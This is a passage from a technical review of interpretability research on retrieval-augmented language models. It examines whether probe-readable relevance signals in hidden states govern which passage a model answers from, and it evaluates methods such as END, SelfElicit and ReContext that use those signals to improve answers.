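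The probes could detect similarity of meaning, but the retriever seemed to rank passages mostly by matching words. This illustrates the objection about topic and shared words, since a probe for meaning can succeed on a model whose decisions depend on vocabulary. However, the erasure removed only linear information, so the retriever may still have used similarity of meaning in a nonlinear form. A retriever also differs from a language model that reads the question and passages together, and no equivalent result exists for the models in Lu and colleagues' experiments.

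### Grades of evidence

The words "encodes", "uses" and "knows" need progressively stronger evidence:

1. A model encodes relevance if a simple probe can separate relevant passages from near misses on new questions, with topic and wording matched. The probe must also beat control labels and an untrained model, at a layer chosen without the test data. Answerability comes close to this standard, because probes detect it where word-based classifiers fail. The evidence for the relevance of single passages is weaker. The best document probes may rely partly on style, and probes trained on human grades separate near misses poorly.

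2. A model uses relevance if removing or altering the information changes the output more than an equally large random change does. A new probe must fail after the removal, and the output must come from the task in question. Llama-3.1-8B meets most of this standard when it judges passages, since knocking out a small set of attention heads ruins its judgments. Erasing answerability from Flan-UL2 made it abstain less often, though without a comparison with random directions. None of these experiments shows that a model uses its representation of relevance to choose between passages when it answers a question.

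3. A model knows which passage is relevant if the same information can guide several kinds of behaviour. Altering it should change which passage the model cites, which answer it gives and whether it abstains, and should do so under prompts that the researchers did not use to find it. Philosophers set further conditions for belief. No result on relevance meets even the experimental part of this standard.

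For choosing a passage to answer from, the evidence therefore supports "encodes", with reservations about near misses, but not yet "uses" or "knows".

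## Why does the relevance signal fail to govern the answer?

Researchers have several explanations for why a model's output can contradict a signal in its hidden states, but they have tested most of these explanations on tasks simpler than answering from documents. *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, by Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account. In their task, a model has to repeat a value from earlier in the prompt, and they trace many errors to the last stage, where the model converts its hidden state into a word.

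### A task with 50 possible answers

In the basic task, the prompt assigns "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then asks for the value of KEY1, which is "apple". A harder version assigns several values to one key in turn and asks for the first, so the latest value competes with the right one. Each value is a single token from a set of about 50 words, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time. Karim and colleagues varied the filler from 256 to 2,048 tokens and, in their main experiments, repeated the competing word 12 times within it.

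Single-token answers make the comparison between probe and model fairer than in Lu and colleagues' key-value task, because both have the same 50 words as possible answers. The probe also predicts the answer itself rather than its position in the prompt.

A model can fail this task by not entering "answer mode", which means that its next token isn't one of the candidates, or by entering answer mode and choosing the wrong candidate. Two margins between output scores separate these errors:

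gate margin = (highest score of any candidate) − (highest score of any other token)

value margin = (score of the correct candidate) − (highest score of any other candidate)

Suppose the model gives "banana" a score of 9, "apple" 7 and a line break 6. The gate margin is 9 − 6 = 3, so the model names a candidate. The value margin is 7 − 9 = −2, so it names the wrong one, "banana". If the line break scored 10, the gate margin would be −1 and the model would not answer.

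With 256 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B got 10.7% of the basic prompts right. It chose a wrong candidate in 65% of its errors and named no candidate in the rest. With 512 filler tokens, it chose a wrong candidate in 98% of its errors. These proportions depend heavily on the filler. When the filler was a single repeated token, Qwen named no candidate in 79% of its errors at 256 tokens and in all of them at 1,024. The researchers repeated the competing word to produce wrong choices, so their figures do not show how common such choices are in ordinary prompts.

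### The probe's score on wrong answers

Karim and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's hidden states at the last token and tested it only on prompts where the model had chosen a wrong candidate. In the basic task with 256 filler tokens, the final-layer probe identified the correct word in 73.9% of these errors. Lu and colleagues did not report such a figure for their own tasks.

The paper compares this with the 2% expected from guessing, but a stricter baseline would be a probe that detects only which words appear as values in the prompt and picks one at random. In the basic task, which has two values, such a probe would be right half the time. The 73.9% is well above that, so the hidden state does seem to encode which word belongs to KEY1. The other results are less convincing. In the basic task with 512 filler tokens, the probe scored 39.0%. In the harder version, which has three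 values, picking one at random would score 33%, and the probe scored 35.4% with 256 filler tokens and 12.4% with 512.

### Available and used information

To express the gap as a single quantity, the paper uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let V be the correct word, H the hidden state at the last token and Y the candidate with the highest output score. Then

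available information = I(V;H),

used information = I(V;Y),

routing efficiency = I(V;Y) / I(V;H).

The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms. Identifying one of 50 equally likely words takes ln 50 = 3.91 nats.

The model computes Y from H, so Y cannot contain information about V that H lacks. Used information therefore cannot exceed available information in any model, and only the size of the gap between them is a finding about a particular model. Even a large gap can be uninformative, because a hidden state that merely preserved the prompt would contain the full 3.91 nats. Probes avoid this problem because they measure only the information that a simple classifier can read.

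Used information follows from accuracy through Fano's inequality. With M equally likely candidates and an error rate ε,

I(V;Y) ≥ ln M − h(ε) − ε ln(M − 1), where h(ε) = −ε ln ε − (1 − ε) ln(1 − ε).

In the run with the probe, Qwen's highest-scoring candidate was correct 25.5% of the time, so ε = 0.745 and

I(V;Y) ≥ 3.912 − 0.568 − 2.899 ≈ 0.45 nats.

The same formula with the probe's accuracy of 0.739 gives 3.912 − 0.574 − 1.016 ≈ 2.32 nats, about five times as much.

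The 2.32 nats is only a proxy for available information. The formula assumes that all 50 words are equally likely to be correct, which is true of the prompts as a whole but may not be true of the errors. If only 10 of the words ever led to errors, there would be at most ln 10 = 2.30 nats to learn on those trials, which is less than 2.32. The 0.45 nats covers all the trials and is a lower bound, so the true value may be higher. A model that always swapped "apple" and "banana" would get both words wrong every time, yet you could tell from its answers exactly which was correct. The difference, 2.32 − 0.45, therefore does not measure unused information. The probe's 73.9% on wrong answers is easier to interpret and needs no conversion.

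The paper also considers how much evidence a model needs in order to overcome a bias. The researchers hide the correct value behind a placeholder and measure how often the model still produces it. Suppose that happens 5% of the time because the model favours the latest value. To be right 90% of the time, it then needs at least

0.9 ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.38 nats

of evidence (the paper prints 2.25). So a signal can be present and readable but still too weak to outweigh a competing tendency.

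### Where the error arises

Karim and colleagues used activation patching to look for the source of the errors. They paired each clean prompt, which had random filler, with a corrupted prompt that had the same keys and values but filler full of the competing word. They copied one layer's attention or feed-forward output from the clean run into the corrupted run and measured how much of the correct word's lead over its competitor returned.

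The largest effects came from late attention. One attention layer restored 18% of the lead in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 23% in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 36% in Gemma-2-2B-it. Copying the last feed-forward output reduced the lead by 20% in Qwen and 19% in Gemma. The paper concludes from this that late attention restores the right value and late feed-forward networks corrupt it. Llama fits this conclusion poorly, since copying its last feed-forward output raised the lead by 7%.

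The negative scores are also weak evidence that feed-forward networks cause the errors. A negative score means the correct word did worse with the feed-forward output from the clean run than with that from the corrupted run. If the feed-forward network had caused the error in the corrupted run, replacing its output should have helped. The published results also cover only the last eight layers of each model, so the errors could begin earlier.

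*When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills* (2026) reports a similar experiment with retrieved text. The researchers ran a model once with supportive text and once with conflicting text, then copied hidden states from the supportive run into the conflicting one. Copying the state from an early step of the answer restored the model's preference for the valid answer much more than copying the states for the retrieved text did. So the state at that step strongly affects the answer, but it would do so wherever the error began, because it already combines everything the model has read and directly determines the next word.

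### Restating the evidence

In a further experiment, Karim and colleagues repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens in the filler before the question. In the basic task with 1,024 filler tokens, Qwen2.5-3B went from 0 correct answers out of 400 to 399. Other results were mostly large too:

| Model | Task | Filler tokens | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Basic | 1,024 | 0% | 99.8% |
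| Qwen2.5-3B | First of several values | 1,024 | 0% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Basic | 2,048 | 0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | First of several values | 2,048 | 0% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | First of several values | 1,024 | 44.0% | 96.8% |

According to the paper, Llama failed in the fourth row because it no longer entered answer mode. Restating a value does not fix that.

The experiment shows that the models can do the task when the evidence is close to the question, but not that they already had the information and failed to use it. Restating the value puts a new copy near the question, which the researchers say also increases the available information. They trained no probes at 1,024 tokens, where the most striking result occurs, and their other probes found much less at 512 tokens than at 256. They also designed controls that insert an irrelevant or false statement in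 the same format, but report no results for them.

In a more natural test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it had to find a value in notes and choose it from a randomly ordered list. With 2,048 filler tokens, restating raised Llama from 43% to 60% and Gemma from 82% to 100%. But Llama scored only 43.5% with no filler, so distance was not its main problem. Karim and colleagues say their explanation is untested for answering questions from documents, where a model has to decide which passage supports an answer and no key in the prompt matches the question exactly.

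### Relevance computed too late

Perhaps relevance becomes readable only after the layers that could have used it. Lu and colleagues found that when the relevant document is at a position where answers are less accurate, its location becomes readable later in the network. Qwen2.5-3B's probe scores also fit this explanation, rising from 2% at the input to 8% at layer 18 and 74% at the final layer. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model had little influence on later layers' computations, although they still affected the output. Relevance information that arrived that late could change word probabilities but would do little to shape later computations.

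The best causal evidence comes from vision-language models. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026) gave models a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo", then asked about the subject by name or with a picture. They used only cases in which the model recognised the subject and could recall the true fact without the false statement.

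When a prompt contradicted Gemma-3-12B's parametric knowledge of which country a building is in, the model answered from that knowledge in 2% of cases if the question named the building and 83% if it showed a picture. For named buildings, it otherwise mostly followed the prompt. Paraselli and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. A model normally recalls facts in the early and middle feed-forward networks, at the tokens for the subject. Attention to the conflicting statement suppresses this recall when the subject is named, but the model identifies a pictured subject too late for the suppression to work.

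Three interventions support this explanation. Disabling the early and middle feed-forward networks at the subject's tokens moved answers about pictures towards the prompt but affected answers about names much less. Blocking attention from a name to the false statement brought back the parametric answer, and this depended largely on the feed-forward networks. Inserting the picture's hidden states from a late layer into the first layer, so that the model had the identified subject from the start, lowered the rate of parametric answers nearly to the rate for names.

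So a model can compute something too late for it to affect the answer. In these experiments, though, the late information was the identity of the subject in a picture, and the problem mostly disappeared in several of the models when the question named the subject. None of these studies tests the idea on passages, which researchers could do by moving a late relevance signal into earlier layers and checking whether the model then answers from the right passage.

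### A return to parametric knowledge

In late layers, hidden states with a relevant passage move back towards the state without a passage. Yeh and Li suggest, based on this, that late layers increasingly favour parametric knowledge. The two states could also converge for a simpler reason, for example because the model is about to start its answer with similar words in both cases.

Parametric knowledge cannot explain the typical error with near misses. A model that answers "John Bradfield" to the Opera House question has taken the name from the wrong passage in the prompt.

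Evidence also suggests that models usually follow a passage when it conflicts with their parametric knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work that attributes ignored passages to attention heads that lose the copied text and feed-forward networks that overwrite it. But in its own tests with a single passage, four of the five models followed the passage 94% to 100% of the time, whether or not they were certain of the learned answer. It also cites a study in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made six models disregard their learned answers in over 60% of cases.

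*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) reports the effects of disrupting a part of the hidden state that helps models use context. In Qwen3-8B, the disruption cut the preference for answers from the prompt by up to 75% in relative terms and left accuracy on learned facts almost unchanged. The disruption did not specifically favour the learned answer over an arbitrary wrong one, so a model that stops using its context doesn't automatically return to what it learned in training.

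### A relevant passage not tied to the answer

Alternatively, the model may represent which passage is relevant but not connect this to the words it might write. The relevance of the passages containing "Utzon" and "Bradfield" would then not affect which name it writes.

In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that words in a prompt become more probable as answers even when they are irrelevant, an effect they call contextual entrainment. They tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models on short factual prompts. For example, putting "Japan is in Asia" before a question about Greece's continent made "Asia" a more probable answer. Words from unrelated sentences also became more probable, as did a single random word placed before the question. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

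Entrainment alone often won't change the answer. The distracting words usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001 and became 10 to 100 times more probable, and even a hundredfold rise from 0.001 gives only 0.1. A near-miss passage can also make a word a plausible answer, for example by presenting Bradfield as someone who oversaw the design of a Sydney landmark.

Niu and colleagues found that 3% to 10% of attention heads produce much of the effect, and that switching them off brought the output close to what it was without any context. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the search for these heads covered only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The heads may not be specific to one type of fact. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) searched across several types at once and found heads whose removal reduced distraction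 and damaged ordinary completions less than removing heads found for a single type.

Competition for attention could separate relevance from the answer in another way. Gao and colleagues point out that the relevant passage and the near misses compete for a fixed total of attention. If all passages have the same length and the relevant one leads each of n near misses by Δ in the scores that determine attention, its share is

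1 / (1 + n e^(−Δ)).

Suppose the relevant passage competes with 29 near misses and its attention score is 3 higher than each of theirs. It then receives 41% of the attention, and each near miss receives only 2%. A probe could easily identify the relevant passage, yet 59% of the information that attention carries forward would come from near misses. The answer is most likely to be wrong when several near misses push it toward the same wrong word, or when one near miss scores much higher than the others.

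Models also copy an answer one token at a time. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) studied the heads that copy words from the relevant text into the reply, and found that different heads do this at different steps. When the researchers disabled the heads active at a given step, other heads could not replace them. A signal at the last token of the prompt might therefore identify the right passage without controlling the heads that copy the answer a few words later.

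This explanation fits near-miss errors best, because it accounts for wrong answers that come from the prompt. The evidence is still indirect. A direct test would alter the relevance signal and measure whether the copying heads shift their attention to another passage. Trouble with copying also can't be the only cause of such gaps. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports a similar gap on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, which don't require the model to copy an answer from a passage. The probe's reading reversed when the researchers reversed the evidence, and random directions in the hidden state did no better than chance.

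### The instruction to answer

A prompt that requires an answer may override a model's internal signal that the passages don't support one. This explains a large part of the gap between signal and answer for unanswerable questions, since the models Slobodkin and colleagues tested abstained far more often once the prompt allowed it.

Instruction-following explains much less when the prompt contains the right answer, because following the instruction would then mean giving that answer. The test with notes in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* allowed models to abstain. With 2,048 filler tokens, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in 43% of cases and abstained in 5.5%, so it gave a wrong answer about half the time.

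### The right part of the picture

Vision-language models show a similar gap between attending to the evidence and answering correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used pictures in which people had marked the region containing the evidence for a question. They measured how much attention each layer gave that region, separately for right and wrong answers. Early layers attended mainly to the text, while deeper layers attended much more to the marked region than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong.

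Liu and colleagues offer two explanations, both drawn from earlier research. The language part of these models is much larger than the part that processes pictures, so familiar word patterns may override visual evidence. In one example, a model answered "nano receiver" to a question about a Logitech product, probably because "Logitech" and "nano receiver" often occur together in training text. Alternatively, models may underuse pictures for the same reasons that they underuse retrieved passages. Liu and colleagues do not test either explanation directly, but they report that highlighting the regions found by deep-layer attention improved accuracy in several model families, which suggests that the attention carried useful information.

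However, attention to a region does not prove that the model read it correctly, since a model could focus on a small label and still misread the letters. In examples from *When RAG Hurts* (2026), adding retrieved text moved attention away from the relevant part of the picture, and the model answered wrongly. The attention in those cases does not show that the model had found the evidence.

### Does a larger model have a smaller gap?

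The available results depend more on model family than on size. In the basic task with 1,024 filler tokens, Gemma-2-2B-it, the smallest of the three models, was right 99.8% of the time, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 45.5% and Qwen2.5-3B never. The results from Paraselli and colleagues are just as uneven. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model answered from parametric knowledge when the question showed a picture instead of a name.

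| Model | Country of a building | Artist of a work |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | +80.8 | +31.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.7 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +13.0 | +48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +2.5 | +39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | +20.3 | +9.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | +10.1 | +48.6 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +7.2 | +47.3 |

The gap almost vanishes in the larger Gemma but persists in the largest Qwen and Ministral models.

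Huq and colleagues compared probes with replies for answerability and still found a gap between them at 32 billion parameters. We don't know whether the gap for relevance shrinks with model size, because measuring it would require a probe and answer accuracy on the same questions for several sizes of one model.

### Does reasoning close the gap?

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. It could use them to copy the key sentence from the relevant passage, which would put the evidence close to the answer, much as Karim and colleagues did by restating the value. But they supplied the correct value, while a reasoning model has to select the evidence itself and may restate similar but wrong evidence.

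In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 benchmarks, with and without distracting text. The table shows accuracy on the three benchmarks that involve retrieval, without a distractor and with a near-miss distractor.

| Model | SealQA | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 → 64.0 | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 → 59.2 | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 |
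| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 60.4 → 41.4 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 → 37.6 | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 54.4 → 41.5 | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.8 → 31.7 | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.0 → 21.1 | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 |

Reasoning did not protect the seven models from near-miss passages. Accuracy fell in all 21 cases, by 29 points on average. A language model wrote these passages to suit each question, so they may mislead more than the ones a retriever would return. All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

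The models also reasoned for longer and were less accurate when the distractor resembled the question more closely. Lee and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning in the presence of distractors often makes answers worse. The data are equally consistent with a confusing distractor causing both the longer reasoning and the error. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) suggests that distracting documents may redirect the early steps of reasoning, after which the model fails to recover.

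Training can encourage a model to restate the right evidence. Lee and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train three models, rewarding them for correct answers and, in one version, also for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information in a marked part of their reasoning. When the prompt included near misses, all three models trained with the extra reward beat their untrained versions on all three retrieval benchmarks. But they beat models rewarded only for correct answers in just five of those nine cases, so the extra reward added little there. The paper reports a more consistent advantage when averaging over all 11 benchmarks.

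Asking for step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help vision-language models either. In tests by Paraselli and colleagues, it made Ministral-3-8B answer from parametric knowledge about 29 percentage points less often for both names and pictures, so the difference between them hardly changed. The difference shrank in Gemma-3-12B, but mainly because the model became worse at following the prompt when answering about names.

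Written reasoning can also end in a wrong answer when the model's hidden states contain the information needed for the right one. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) studied arithmetic problems with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers copied hidden states from written reasoning into a run in which the model answered directly. The model then often gave the right answer, even when the original reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

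In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-2-9B had to choose the next closing bracket in a nested sequence after a chain of reasoning. It got every answer wrong, while a probe recovered the depth of nesting with 82% accuracy. This does not show that the model had the answer, because depth doesn't determine which type of bracket to close. The reasoning also states the depth at each step, so the probe may only be detecting what was just written.

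No published study appears to have probed a reasoning model for which passage is relevant while it answers with near misses in the prompt. Lee and colleagues studied one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, on arithmetic problems with irrelevant additions, and found that its attention to the additions was higher when it answered wrongly. Huq and colleagues did the closest work with probes, but tested only one reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, on one task, and found no gap with its best prompt. That task concerned whether to answer rather than which passage to answer from.

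## Can the internal signal be used to correct the answer?

Researchers have improved models' answers by reading an internal relevance signal and using it to change the prompt. The gains are large on one synthetic task and modest on most ordinary questions. Early noise dropping (END, 2025) deletes the parts of the context that a probe scores as useless, and SelfElicit (2025) marks the sentences that receive the most attention. The model then runs again on the changed prompt to produce its answer.

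### Early noise dropping

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *END*, proposed a method with five steps:

1. Split the context into chunks and attach the question to each one.
2. Run each chunk separately through the early layers of the model, up to layer 13.
3. Score each chunk by applying a linear probe to the hidden state at its last token.
4. Keep the 30% of chunks with the highest scores.
5. Join these chunks and run the whole model on the shorter prompt to get the answer.

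The language model itself needs no training. For each dataset, the researchers trained the probe on 1,000 questions, using pairs of chunks in which only one contained the answer.

A synthetic task was built to control how similar the distractors were to the relevant chunk. A typical question asks for Jack's password to his green wooden Benz phone. One chunk contains that password, and 12 others contain misleading text. The difficulty level, from 0 to 4, is how many of five attributes (owner, colour, material, brand and item) a distractor shares with the target. A level 4 distractor might give the password to Jack's green wooden Benz laptop.

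The table shows the share of correct answers at level 4. In the "asked to filter" column, the model first labeled each chunk yes or no for whether it contained the answer, then answered from the chunks labeled yes. Probe recall is the share of questions for which END kept the relevant chunk.

| Model | Everything in context | Asked to filter | END | Probe recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
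| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.99 |

With everything in context, Llama did about as well as picking one of the 13 passwords at random. END raised its accuracy almost tenfold and worked far better than asking it to filter. For Qwen and Mistral, asking them to filter worked better than END.

### Why accuracy stays below recall

Llama answered 68% of the level 4 questions correctly, although the relevant chunk survived in 99% of them, probably because near misses survived too. Keeping 30% of 13 chunks leaves about four, so Llama usually had to choose between the right password and three very similar ones. If it never answers correctly without the relevant chunk, it chose correctly in 0.68 / 0.99 = 69% of the cases where that chunk was present, compared with 25% for random choice among four.

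The results at level 3 support this explanation. END kept just as many distractors as at level 4, but they shared only three attributes with the target, and Llama's accuracy was 0.98. The remaining errors at level 4 therefore seem to come from the original problem of choosing between near misses in the same prompt.

The fixed 30% cut may also explain why asking the model to judge each chunk separately worked better for Qwen and Mistral. That method can reject all 12 distractors, whereas END keeps about three of them however well the probe ranks the chunks.

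A probe can achieve high recall even though near misses overlap with relevant passages in hidden states, because the relevant chunk only has to rank in the top four. Suppose each of the 12 near misses has a 10% chance of outscoring the relevant chunk, independently of the others. The relevant chunk then ranks first only 0.9¹² = 28% of the time, but it ranks in the top four 97% of the time. Real comparisons are not independent, because all 12 involve the same relevant chunk, so the exact figures would differ.

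The kappa scores that Bernardelle and colleagues used are stricter, because every near miss that a probe accepts counts as an error. The training data also differ. Jin and colleagues trained their probes on 1,000 questions from the same dataset as the test questions, while the kappa scores come from TREC DL20, which has only 54 queries.

### Results on ordinary questions

The gains were much smaller on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The scores below are F1 scores, based on the words an answer shares with the correct one. In the "hard" sets, the distractors are more similar to the question.

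| Model | Questions | Everything in context | Asked to filter | END |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions, easy | 69.4 | 70.7 | 69.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions, hard | 58.2 | 58.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama3-8B | TriviaQA, hard | 37.8 | 37.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions, easy | 70.2 | 60.1 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions, hard | 55.4 | 54.7 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA, hard | 35.7 | 36.4 | 36.9 |
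| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions, easy | 61.8 | 48.4 | 57.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions, hard | 48.6 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, hard | 35.6 | 37.3 | 37.2 |

Compared with leaving everything in context, END raised the score in five of the nine rows and lowered it in four, with an average gain of 0.3 points. The paper's reported improvement of more than 10% must therefore come mainly from the password task. The largest gains on ordinary questions were 3 to 4 points, for Llama and Qwen on the hard version of Natural Questions, which had more noise.

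Mistral lost 4 points on the easy version even though the probe kept the relevant chunk almost every time. Jin and colleagues suggest that a single metric may not capture their method's benefits, but this doesn't explain the drop, because the score without filtering uses the same metric. The deleted chunks may have contained useful background, or the model may have worded its answers differently when the prompt was shorter.

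On these questions, END usually did better than asking the model to filter the chunks, and the difference was largest where asking lowered scores the most. On the easy Natural Questions, asking lowered Qwen's score by 10 points and Mistral's by 13, presumably because the models rejected some chunks that contained the answer.

### Checks on the probe

Jin and colleagues tested whether the probe could have learned the task without the model's training. They randomised each model's weights except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, and trained new probes. For Llama, the probe's F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.60 on the password task, from 0.91 to 0.71 on Natural Questions and from 0.90 to 0.66 on TriviaQA. The drops were similar for Qwen and Mistral. If half the test chunks are relevant, labelling every chunk relevant scores 0.67, so the probes on the randomised models learned little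 or nothing, and most of the signal comes from the models' training.

In another test, the researchers removed the question from the prompt but kept the probe they had trained with the question present. Recall, which had been between 0.96 and 1.00, fell to 0.25 on the password task and 0.36 on the other two datasets. Keeping 30% of the chunks at random would give a recall of about 0.30. A probe that relied on the style of the relevant chunks should have done better, so the result is evidence that the signal depends on the question.

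The change of format may explain some of the drop. Moving the question in front of the context also lowered recall, to about 0.7 on TriviaQA, though by much less than removing the question did. A more precise control would keep the format and substitute a question that the chunk does not answer.

Each probe reading comes from a prompt with only one chunk, whereas Lu and colleagues read hidden states while the model had all the documents in its prompt. END's recall therefore does not show that the right password could still be identified from Llama's hidden states when all 13 chunks were in one prompt. Splitting the context made it possible to delete chunks, but it may also have made the signal clearer.

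### The cost of dropping chunks

For ten chunks of length L, Jin and colleagues estimate costs on the assumption that the work grows with the square of a text's length. They assume that a model asked to filter keeps two chunks, while END keeps three:

- everything in context: (10L)² = 100L²
- asked to filter: (10L)² + (2L)² = 104L²
- END: (13/32)(10L)² + (3L)² ≈ 49.6L²

The factor 13/32 reflects the fact that END's first stage uses 13 of Llama's 32 layers.

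This calculation treats the first stage as one text of length 10L, although the chunks run separately. Under the same assumption, ten separate chunks take 10L² computation. END then takes about 13.1L² and asking takes 14L², so both need far less computation than putting everything in context, and END has little advantage over asking. In practice, much of a model's computation grows in proportion to length rather than to its square, which favours END over asking but reduces the saving from splitting the text.

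In timing tests, END was faster on long inputs. At about 32,000 tokens, Llama3-8B took 3.1 seconds with END and 6.2 seconds without it. At 4,000 tokens, END was slower, taking 1.5 seconds compared with 1.2 without it.

### SelfElicit

Deleting text is risky when an answer depends on several passages. *SELFELICIT* (Liu, Amjad and colleagues, 2025) keeps the whole context and marks the relevant sentences. It identifies them using attention, which requires no probe or labelled examples.

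The model first reads the ordinary prompt and generates one token. Let a_j(ℓ) be the attention that token j of the context receives in layer ℓ at that moment, averaged over all the attention heads in the layer. The score of sentence i in layer ℓ is the average over its tokens,

ā_i(ℓ) = (1/|s_i|) Σ a_j(ℓ), summed over the tokens j in sentence s_i,

where |s_i| is the number of tokens. The final score averages this over a set E of layers, by default the later half of the model:

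e_i = (1/|E|) Σ ā_i(ℓ), summed over the layers ℓ in E.

The method marks every sentence with

e_i ≥ α × max(e),

where max(e) is the highest score of any sentence and α is usually 0.5. It puts a text marker before and after each of these sentences, adds an instruction saying that the markers show important evidence, and runs the model again.

Suppose the Opera House sentence scores 0.010, the Harbour Bridge sentence 0.006 and the penguin sentence 0.001. With α at 0.5, the cut-off is 0.005, so the method marks both Sydney sentences. Raising α to 0.7 would mark only the Opera House sentence. But a high α can exclude necessary evidence when a question depends on two or more sentences.

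Across Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, deeper layers gave evidence sentences much more attention per token than other sentences, even when the model answered wrongly. This is an average over wrong answers, so it does not show how often the evidence ranked first in individual cases. Over all HotpotQA answers, right and wrong, scores from the later half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers separated evidence from other sentences with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with only 0.59 for scores from the first quarter.

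### HotpotQA results

HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one passage. The table compares five ways of prompting Llama-3.1-8B on 7,405 of these questions.

| Method | Correct (%) | Tokens written | Time per question (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 58.9 | 6.7 | 161 |
| Chain-of-thought instruction | 60.4 | 6.5 | 163 |
| Mark the whole context | 60.7 | 6.5 | 164 |
| Ask the model to extract the evidence, then mark it | 66.3 | 75.8 | 1,419 |
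| SelfElicit | 68.5 | 7.0 | 205 |

The paper calls the score "exact match", but for several models it is higher than the word-overlap score, which would be impossible if only exact matches counted. The score probably counts any reply that contains the correct answer.

Marking the whole context added less than 2 points, so most of SelfElicit's gain came from choosing which sentences to mark. Asking the model to copy out the evidence achieved more than three quarters of SelfElicit's gain but took about seven times as long.

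The chain-of-thought row is almost no evidence about reasoning, because the researchers added "Think step by step" to a prompt that also told the model to answer directly without explanation. Llama wrote no more than it had with the ordinary prompt. A fair comparison would let the model write out its reasoning and score only the final answer.

SelfElicit raised the same score in 23 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The average gain was 3.5 points, well below the 9.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA. On the same questions, Llama-3.1-70B improved from 71.8% to 75.9%.

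SelfElicit also helped on a version of HotpotQA with added distractors, which made the context about 15 times as long. SelfElicit usually marked less than a tenth of the context. But accuracy was clearly lower than without the distractors, and Liu and colleagues conclude that models could still make better use of the marked evidence.

Attention is also an imperfect measure of relevance. According to *ReAttn* (2026), raw attention scores often overweight words that also occur in the query and underweight relevant evidence. A sentence about the design of another Sydney landmark could therefore receive a marker because it shares words with the query.

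### Successors to SelfElicit

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ReContext*, copy the selected sentences and repeat them just before the question. Karim and colleagues also improved answers by restating evidence, but they supplied the correct evidence themselves, whereas ReContext selects it from the model's attention. The method has four steps:

1. Read the full prompt and measure the attention from its last eight tokens to every token of the context, using a chosen set of attention heads.
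2. Take the highest-scoring tokens and copy the sentences that contain them.
3. Insert the copies between the context and the question.
4. Repeat the selection with the new prompt, add any new sentences, and then answer.

The researchers tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on eight benchmarks with contexts of 128,000 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.30. Qwen3-4B improved the most, from 0.13 to 0.22, while Llama3-8B improved from 0.31 to 0.35. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-4B rose from 0.04 to 0.30, but Llama3-8B, which already scored 0.69, gained only 0.01.

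Repeating the evidence also helped when Qwen3-4B wrote out its reasoning before answering. The model's average over five scores on three benchmarks rose from 28.0 to 32.6.

Zhao and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that each round of repetition moves the hidden state closer to the answer. In their experiments, however, accuracy on PopQA stopped improving after two rounds. The experiments also leave out SelfElicit, so they don't show whether repeating evidence works better than marking it.

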